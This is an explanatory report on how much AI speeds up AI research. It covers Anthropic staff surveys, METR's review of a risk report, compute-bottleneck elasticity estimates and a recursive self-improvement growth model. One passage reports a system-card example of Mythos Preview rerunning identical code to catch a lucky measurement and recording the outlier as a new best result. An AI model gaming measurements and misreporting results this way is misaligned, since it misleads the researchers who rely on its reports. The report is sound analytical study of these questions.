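The surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so a few very high estimates can raise the average a lot. The 16 respondents for Opus 4.6 estimated gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%.

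The best-known result comes from the poll about Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a technical report published in April 2026, Anthropic gives the geometric mean of the answers as "on the order of 4×" compared with no AI assistance. A geometric mean multiplies the answers together instead of adding them, which reduces the influence of very large ones. For answers of 1, 4 and 16, it is 4, while the ordinary average is 7. Anthropic reported in June that the median was also about 4×.

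Part of the apparent rise from 2 to 4 between the two models may come from the change in respondents and questions. The fourfold figure is higher than the answers in METR's survey, even those about speed. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model that was not generally available, and they may be better at using it. They were also estimating output rather than value.

METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would make their estimates too high. The March poll partly guarded against this by asking respondents to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. But those projects can still include many small tasks that people would have skipped without AI, such as extra charts and repeated checks.

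Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate such gains. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

Some of Anthropic's other observations also suggest caution. In the first weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, several claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

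The system card also includes examples of work that only looks productive. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments at the end of a project to make code faster. In most of them, it reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one such outlier as a new best result. A researcher who counted experiments would overestimate how much useful work the model did.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

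Anthropic also used the survey of 16 people to judge risk. Opus 4.6 had scored too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for the tests to rule out dangerous abilities, so the company relied mainly on its employees' opinions. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, and said none of the participants believed the model met that threshold.

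METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the survey could not support this conclusion. The lowest answer anyone could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would therefore have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or zero.

The wording may also have pushed people toward low answers. Respondents first read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for "ruling out" a level of risk, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It had more serious doubts about whether people can judge AI's effect on their work at all, especially when they have spent little time with a model and have to imagine how much better it could become.

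Five of the 16 people did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure can still bias the result, because it gives only the people who reported higher risk a chance to change their minds.

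One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic intended it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a "no", which METR considered a significant error. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered.

After receiving the criticisms, Anthropic was expected to correct the count and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR therefore published two versions of its review, one for the original report and one that assumed these changes. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, there was no credible report that the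 model had automated a field of research.

Anthropic asked 18 people the same kind of question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that discussing the answers with the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had before, but it held no such discussions this time.

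### What a true fourfold gain would mean

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that the fourfold gain, if real, would be a reason to expect automated AI research much sooner. The median forecast for AI that can take over coding would move from about four years away to 1.3 years, and the forecast for AI that matches people at AI research would move from five years to 2.5.

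Most of this change comes from what a fourfold gain would imply about current models, rather than from the faster progress it would cause. If AI already made researchers four times as productive, it would have to be closer to replacing them than Greenblatt had thought, so less further progress would be needed.

The argument depends on what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research distinguishes several possibilities:

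- **Faster people.** The company would be equally happy with no AI if all its staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing.
- **More people.** The company would be equally happy with no AI if it had four times as many staff with the same skills and knowledge. This is worth much less than making the existing staff faster.
- **Slower current work.** Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is uplift on new tasks, so Cadillac tasks can inflate it.

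Greenblatt's argument is about making people faster, not adding more of them. METR's question about months is close to this, while its question about replacements is closer to adding people. Greenblatt roughly guesses that Mythos was worth making everyone at Anthropic about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Kwa later estimated about 2.5, based on the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge, which is between Greenblatt's guess and the survey result.

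Even if employees really were four times as fast, AI progress would not be. Greenblatt estimates the effect in two steps. The first is a formula for progress in algorithms:

speed of algorithmic progress = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff become four times as fast and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. In the second step, Greenblatt assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, account for the other third. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast as without AI.

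The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent on staff speed. With those values, the same fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. Under the central formula, Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55 implies that progress is only about 18% faster. In February 2026, Amodei similarly put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, though he did not define the term precisely either.

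Anthropic's estimates imply a much weaker link between productivity and progress. The company treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold for dangerous acceleration, and estimates that reaching it through productivity would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, about ten times what it observed. If progress scales as productivity raised to a constant exponent, that exponent would be about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks that making staff about 5.3 times as fast would double the pace, and that a true fortyfold gain would increase it far more.

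The two positions may be closer than they seem. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may mean a fortyfold answer on its own survey, which might reflect employees' general impressions more than any defined quantity. If people who are 1.55 times as fast report a gain of 4, they might report 40 well before they were 40 times as fast. Anthropic could then be right about its survey and Greenblatt right about the economics, but researchers would have to work out what the survey measures before using its result in a growth model. A later model nevertheless uses the fourfold figure as an input.

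Anthropic later published more detail on how it conducted the March poll in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report states that AI has significantly sped up AI research at Anthropic but has not yet doubled its speed.

### Better questions, and a month without AI

METR and Greenblatt both want companies to define what they are measuring before asking anyone to estimate it. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, although value is harder to think about and even a perfect estimate would cover only the individual. Adding up employees' personal gains will miss the value of any team reorganization that AI makes possible, and of research by agents that isn't part of any one employee's work. Greenblatt also wants to know the exact wording of each question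 and how long people spent answering.

METR and Greenblatt differ somewhat on whom to ask. METR suggests managers and staff who study productivity, since they are closer to decisions about what spending on AI achieves. Greenblatt prefers employees who understand the different kinds of uplift in detail and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not typical of the company. A manager can compare several teams and has less reason to confuse enjoyable work with useful work, but still has to guess what those teams would have done without AI. People who have thought hard about uplift will make fewer mistakes about definitions, but they may have similar opinions about AI. Asking both groups the same question would show how much the choice matters. An outside organization could ask it at several companies, which would also make the companies' answers comparable.

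METR also wants to survey the same people again. In March 2027, it could compare what they report then with the 2.5 they predicted. People may forecast more carefully if they know someone will check their forecasts. But both numbers would be opinions, so someone who always overestimates AI's value could appear to forecast accurately.

METR proposes taking AI away from some respondents for a month to get beyond opinions. In METR's first survey, the question about giving up salary was hypothetical, so a careless answer had no consequences. Researchers could instead ask each person for the smallest payment they would accept to lose AI, then carry out the exchange for a few people chosen at random. Respondents would have a reason to answer carefully, because naming too low a price could leave them without AI for less than it was worth to them, and naming too high a price could lose them a payment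 they would have liked. Asking employers for their price would be better still, because they receive most of the benefit.

Such a study would be expensive. If the median answer of 29% is accurate, a person who earns $15,000 a month would want about $4,350. The people who matter most here may want more, since METR already had trouble finding developers willing to do even half of their tasks without AI.

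The result could also overstate how much AI helps. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. In a first month without AI, that person would be out of practice and working with code and routines that had developed around AI agents. The drop in output would reflect how much they now depend on AI, and could leave them producing considerably less than if they had never used it.

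## Whether computing power limits research: company data and researchers' answers

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers cover labor but not experiments, so they can't show whether progress would keep getting faster on a fixed stock of chips if AI supplied unlimited research labor. Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress includes both, but because it multiplies the two, it implies that extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. Interviewees who named computing power as a bottleneck might well dispute that.

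Whether computing power limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experimental compute. If it is above one, enough labor can make up for almost any shortage of chips. If it is below one, a fixed number of chips sets a maximum speed for research, however many artificial researchers a company runs.

No leading company plans to keep its stock of chips fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Assuming a fixed stock is still useful, because a company can copy software much faster than it can build data centers. Growth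 models often leave out limits on computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, leaves experimental compute to future research.

### What four companies bought as prices changed

The first attempt to estimate this elasticity for AI companies came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They began by working out what each possible answer would imply once AI can fully replace human researchers:

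- If the elasticity is above one, the acceleration sustains itself whenever r, the returns to research effort, is more than one.
- If it is exactly one, labor counts only in proportion to its weight in the formula. With a weight of one half, r has to be more than two.
- If it is below one, the acceleration sustains itself only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. In that case even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

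They then looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research for the least money buys more of an input when it gets cheaper, and the size of the response shows how easily it can replace the other input. This gives an equation in which σ is the elasticity of substitution:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

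If labor becomes twice as expensive relative to computing power and companies respond by doubling the computing power per employee, σ is one. If they don't change the computing power per employee, σ is zero.

Little of the necessary data is public. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from company accounts for most of DeepMind's years and for OpenAI's time as a nonprofit, and filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. For computing power, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, because that was reportedly the ratio of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

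The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. At that elasticity, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee when labor becomes twice as expensive relative to computing power. That would make labor and computing power strong substitutes.

### The opposite answer from the same data

The equation treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful in 2016 and 2024. But if researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest current ones, each test needs more computing power as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, adding training compute to the equation so that the input is the number of nearly full-size experiments a company can run with its computing power. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this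 one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor is useless without more experiments.

Both answers come from the same shift in spending. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. Computing power itself was getting much cheaper relative to wages, and if companies spend a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper, they must be using it to replace the other one. But the cost of a full-size experiment was rising faster than wages, because training runs were growing so quickly. Measured that way, companies were spending a larger share on an input that was getting more expensive, so they apparently cannot do without it.

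| Version of the analysis | Elasticity, computing power | Elasticity, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the second version. In the first version, changing how they calculated the price of computing power lowered the elasticity to 0.89. That is within the margin of error of one, but an elasticity below one would mean that computing power limits research.

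Neither version is clearly better. Whitfill and Wu consider the data for the first somewhat more reliable, but adding training compute completely changed its result, which should not have happened if that version were correct. For the second version, they set research compute at one third of training compute throughout, so the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Research compute then cancels out of the equation, and the estimate depends only on how headcounts changed with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong for that reason.

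Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling these findings inconclusive, partly because it is still unclear whether larger training runs increase the compute needed for experiments, a question that better data on wages and headcounts would not resolve.

### Where OpenAI's computing power went

The assumption that research compute is one third of training compute also depends on what companies mean by "research" and "training". Epoch AI examined OpenAI's figures for 2024, which came from documents the company showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5, cost about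 $500 million, or 10% of the total.

Most of what OpenAI called training therefore probably consisted of work such as trial runs, generating data and training models that it never released. OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other computing for research and development for every dollar it spent on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed 33 cents of research compute for every dollar of training. If this error is the same every year, it changes only the constant in their equation, but both of their estimates could be wrong if the true ratio has changed over the past decade.

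OpenAI does not seem to be unusual. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

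Denain and Wu also compared the companies to see whether knowledge can replace experiments. A company that learns from its competitors what works should need fewer tests and put more of its computing power into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai splits its computing power in about the same way as OpenAI. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

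Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies currently find them valuable, but not how well a company could manage with the same chips and a thousand times the labor. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate computing power, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A series of such figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data.

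### The case for experiments

Spending shares do help estimate a different quantity, the weight of computing power in the formula. In a competitive market, the share of a research budget spent on an input should equal the elasticity of research to that input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculate that computing power takes between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's research spending, depending on whether they count all salaries or only those of researchers, and whether they include employee equity. They use two thirds as a central estimate.

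This matters even if labor and computing power can substitute for each other fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution is one and computing power has a weight of two thirds, extra labor counts for a third as much. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r then all fall from above one to below one. Progress would have no maximum speed, but the speedup from a burst of extra labor would still fade.

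Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of existing data will reveal much more. Their measures of research input leave out ideas that companies borrow from universities and from other areas of AI, and they have only an average growth rate for software quality. They recommend experiments instead. A company or funder could give researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes and compare how much they each improve an algorithm. Another would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips matters less. A third would measure how much apparent progress in algorithms really comes from better data.

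Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these experiments have limits. Finding out whether an improvement works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organizations can afford. One reader of their article doubted that the results would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary both labor and computing power, and they suggest using AI researchers instead of people to cut the cost. *TasteVal* (2026), a recent benchmark, shows what such a test could look like. An AI system chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out. The system has 120 hours and can use a single chip for at most 40 of them. Repeating the same problems with 10 or 160 hours of chip time, and with one or twenty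 AI researchers, would give a direct estimate of how well labor and computing power substitute for each other at a small scale. The estimate might not hold for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Three questions for research managers

The cheapest proposal is still Cunningham and colleagues' survey of research managers, with separate questions about doubling the number of researchers, doubling the computing power, and doubling both.

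A standard formula shows what the answers would imply. Let L be the amount of research labor and K the computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. Suppose that the two have equal weight, and that doubling both doubles progress, which economists call constant returns. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, the formula is:

progress = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

With twice the researchers, L is 2 and progress is 1 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33 times as fast. With unlimited researchers, the first term disappears and progress is 1 / 0.5, or 2 times as fast. No amount of labor can push it further. For other elasticities σ, apart from exactly one, the general form is:

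progress = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is one, progress is the square root of L × K.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 5/6 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 32 |
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

These limits are lower than those for faster coding in Kwa's model. Researchers in that model can move their time from coding to other work, but spare researchers can't substitute for chips.

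Small differences in the survey answers therefore determine the long-run forecast. If a manager expects 41% more progress from twice the researchers, that implies research could speed up without limit. An answer of 40% implies a maximum of 32 times today's speed, though few people could say which of those two numbers they believe. An answer of 26% implies a maximum of less than one and a half times today's speed.

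If managers' answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging about 25 of them is enough to distinguish 1.33 from 1.41, but distinguishing 1.40 from 1.41 would take more than 500. Averaging would not remove a bias that the managers share, and the wording of the question could easily introduce one. In METR's 2026 survey, three questions about roughly the same gain in value had medians from 1.4 to 2, a much wider gap than between the top and bottom rows of the table.

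### Why one question is not enough

The first question alone can mislead even if every manager answers it perfectly. Suppose the elasticity is one and computing power has the weight Ho and Whitfill estimate, two thirds. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and there is no maximum speed. In the table above, the same answer of 1.26 corresponds to an elasticity of one third and a maximum speed of 1.41.

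The second question distinguishes the two cases because doubling computing power gives 1.59 times the progress if its weight is two thirds, but 1.26 times if the weights are equal. The third question is needed because constant returns are an assumption. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling every input may give only 1.6 times the progress, and all the other answers will be lower too.

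We can combine the three answers by multiplying the gain from doubling researchers by the gain from doubling computing power, then comparing the product with the gain from doubling both. If they are equal, as in 1.26 × 1.59 = 2, the elasticity is one. If the product is smaller, as in 1.26 × 1.26 = 1.6, the elasticity is below one and a maximum exists. This test works for any weights, whether or not returns are constant.

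The question also needs a time frame, because a manager who answers for the next quarter may report a much tighter limit than one who answers for the next five years. If a laboratory suddenly doubles its research staff, many of them will spend the first month waiting for chips, but a year later the laboratory may have reorganized its work to suit them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that economists usually find higher elasticities over longer periods, and suggests that fast-thinking AI workers could complete such a reorganization in days or weeks.

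### Could researchers make do with smaller experiments?

Forethought objects to treating chips as the scarce input, because researchers need experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Forethought argues that software progress therefore increases both research labor and the number of experiments, so the argument for a maximum speed no longer holds.

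A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms do not allow more of them because companies use the savings to train larger models. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer nearly full-size experiments, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim. It is weaker against a bottleneck at the leading companies, because they have greatly increased their share of the world's chips and their capacity for large experiments may have fallen much less.

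Suppose better design cuts the computing power each experiment needs to a tenth. With an elasticity of one half, the maximum speed of research would rise from 2 to 20 times today's, but there would still be a maximum. To keep accelerating, researchers would have to keep learning as much from ever smaller experiments. The people Forethought interviewed were unsure whether this would work.

Labor could also improve AI in ways that need few experiments, for instance by building better software around existing models. Forethought argues that a company needs only one successful route to better AI, so it will choose whichever depends least on computing power. But the easiest improvements along that route may run out before the company reaches the next large advance.

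### Beyond anything managers have seen

Managers may have some idea of what doubling their staff would do, since companies have grown that fast. Extending the formula to a thousand times the labor requires assuming that the elasticity stays the same over that whole range, which nobody has tested in AI research or anywhere else.

Economists' estimates for other industries have the same problem. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital, which implies a maximum of about six times today's speed under the equal-weights formula. Forethought points out that the ratio of labor to capital in such studies typically varies by a factor of only about two. The studies also cover adding workers, not making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher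 at a company were as good as its best. If they assumed the same chips, their guess is inconsistent with a maximum of twice today's speed.

Forethought thinks a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible and that the elasticity is most likely between 5/6 and 1. It gives a tentative 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite limited computing power. Forethought based these numbers partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labor, so the numbers are another form of expert judgment.

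An interviewer can also ask about the extreme case directly, as Forethought did with its scenario of 900 times the mental labor. The estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times the speed, which corresponds to elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.93 in the equal-weights formula. At those elasticities, doubling the researchers would make research 1.33 to 1.41 times as fast, so people whose estimates for the extreme case differ tenfold could give almost the same answer about the more familiar case of doubling.

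Companies could gather evidence between these extremes as they add AI agents to their research teams. Even a tenfold increase in effective labor, with the same chips, would lead to very different outcomes depending on the elasticity. With equal weights, the elasticity would be about one half if the team progressed 1.8 times as fast, and close to one if it progressed three times as fast.

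## A growth model calibrated with survey answers

Forecasting from a survey answer about productivity requires linking productivity to the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the product of three factors. They estimate two of them from data on staff, computing power and benchmark scores. They had almost no evidence for the third, so they use Anthropic's poll of its own staff as a rough check.

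### Three factors that must multiply to more than one

In the model, acceleration sustains itself when the strength of the feedback loop through AI capability, plus the direct effect of past ideas on new ones (1−β), is more than one. To make the condition measurable, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. With λ as the elasticity of new ideas to research effort, the condition is:

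(1−β) + λ × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives a simpler version, which holds as long as β is above zero:

(λ/β) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research, the same ratio r that determines the outcome in models of full automation. Nobody can observe λ or β separately, but their ratio can be inferred from growth rates. Growth in research effort speeds up the improvement of algorithms, while the growing stock of past ideas slows it down. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the two effects must have canceled out, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

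Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level fell by two thirds each year, so efficiency tripled. They measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so effort has also roughly tripled, whatever the exact shares. The return to research is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, which is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

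The third factor also comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a factor of 6.5 in the formula. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does, so tripling algorithmic efficiency should add about seven points.

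The remaining factor, the response, is how much one index point adds to research effort. For 1 × response × 6.5 to exceed 1, the response must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. In the past, research effort had to triple every year to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, AI would have to provide that growth in effort by itself. A year's progress in algorithms adds about seven index points, so a 15% gain per point would almost triple research effort.

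### What a fourfold uplift implies

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from one to the other raised its research effort by 15%. No one has measured the effect of so small a step, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift at that time and a fourfold uplift by spring 2026, the figure from the staff poll about Claude Mythos Preview. The average response is then:

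ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

The product 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 is 0.56, so the condition is not met. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

The conclusion holds even if the poll's fourfold figure is too high, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, because a lower figure puts the loop further below the threshold. With a twofold uplift, close to the highest median for value in METR's 2026 survey, the response is about 4% per point and the product is 0.28.

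Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require asking about productivity. A company can get more work from AI researchers by making them more capable or by running more copies of them. Studies of this trade-off imply that one index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the response. Companies do not publish this share, but it would have to be about half for the response to reach 15%, even if a point is worth 30% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running AI researchers compared with staff and experiments. This supports the same conclusion, although the studies of the trade-off are out of date.

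METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's nine authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They still cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Other values for the data

The loop falls short by a factor of less than two, and some of the inputs are more uncertain than that. The estimate that efficiency triples each year is based on models released up to 2023 and covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers the whole process of making a model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about sixfold. The table applies the formula to these and other values. This recalculation is not part of the paper.

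| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Response needed per point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | 11.7-fold |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 9.4% | 4.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7.3% | 3.2-fold |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10.8% | 5.6-fold |
| 60-fold | 3-fold | 4.1% | 1.9-fold |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A fourfold uplift then meets the condition but a twofold uplift does not, so the conclusion depends on whether Anthropic's staff answered accurately. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, even a fourfold uplift falls slightly short.

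Faster growth in research effort means AI has to contribute more of that effort, because each unit of it produced less progress. With tenfold growth in efficiency, a fourfold uplift no longer meets the condition once research effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year. Effort could easily have grown that fast recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calculation because they do not know how much of the total budget it represents. They also note that their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, before this surge.

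The 60-fold figure is the top of a range of 16 to 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. It compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with far less.

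High values for efficiency growth also conflict with the third factor. If each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, tenfold growth adds 15 points a year, and training runs that grow 4.5-fold a year add another ten. The total would be 25 points a year, but Anthropic took more than a year to gain 16 points from all causes. With threefold efficiency growth, the total would be 17 points a year. So if efficiency does grow tenfold a year, each doubling probably adds fewer points than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and the threshold is higher than 7%.

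The third factor could be wrong for another reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useless beyond a certain point unless training runs also grow, so capability would eventually stop rising on a fixed stock of chips. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected training runs to keep growing. A company that could not buy more chips would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs.

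### From individual uplift to research effort

Cunningham and colleagues apply the fourfold uplift to all research effort, although they acknowledge that human labor is only part of it.

The correction can be large. An estimate in their paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If labor has a weight of one third in research effort and computing power for experiments stays the same, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.59. That is 2.9% per index point, below every threshold in the table.

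The result also depends on the starting uplift. Respondents to METR's survey put theirs at 1.3 in March 2025. If that was right for Anthropic, a rise to 4 amounts to 7.0% per point instead of 8.7%, which is slightly too little even if efficiency grows tenfold a year. The staff poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the difference between two other models.

The condition could still be met, because it depends on how much the next point adds, while the calculation gives an average over 16 points. Suppose the first eight points raised research effort by 10% and the next eight raised it from 1.1 to 4 times the original level. The average would still be 9%, but the response over the last eight would be 16%, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the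 step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The latest response is difficult to measure because the index is too imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an error range of 151.5 to 158.4. A one-point difference between successive models could therefore be noise, and dividing a change in productivity by that difference could produce almost any result. Comparing models ten points apart would be more reliable, but would again hide changes within those ten points.

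### Narrow progress and temporary spurts

The model so far has one kind of capability, which helps with both research and everything else. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so AI could keep getting better at writing code and making training runs more efficient while its usefulness to hospitals or law firms grew no faster than before.

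This is most likely where a computer can check the answer. For example, a computer can test whether a program runs faster, so AI can practice on millions of such problems, but there may be too little data for it to learn less well-defined work. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to begin with software, games and mathematics. Some of the acceleration could spread to other work. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

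The distinction also affects the calibration, because two models with the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index could differ greatly in how useful they are to AI researchers. If companies train new models mainly to do research, the response per index point could jump even if no one changes how research works.

Even narrow acceleration may not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. The computing power needed for training falls for a while, but never below half the original amount, because the other process still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches its limit. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, programmers can improve it by at most a factor of two.

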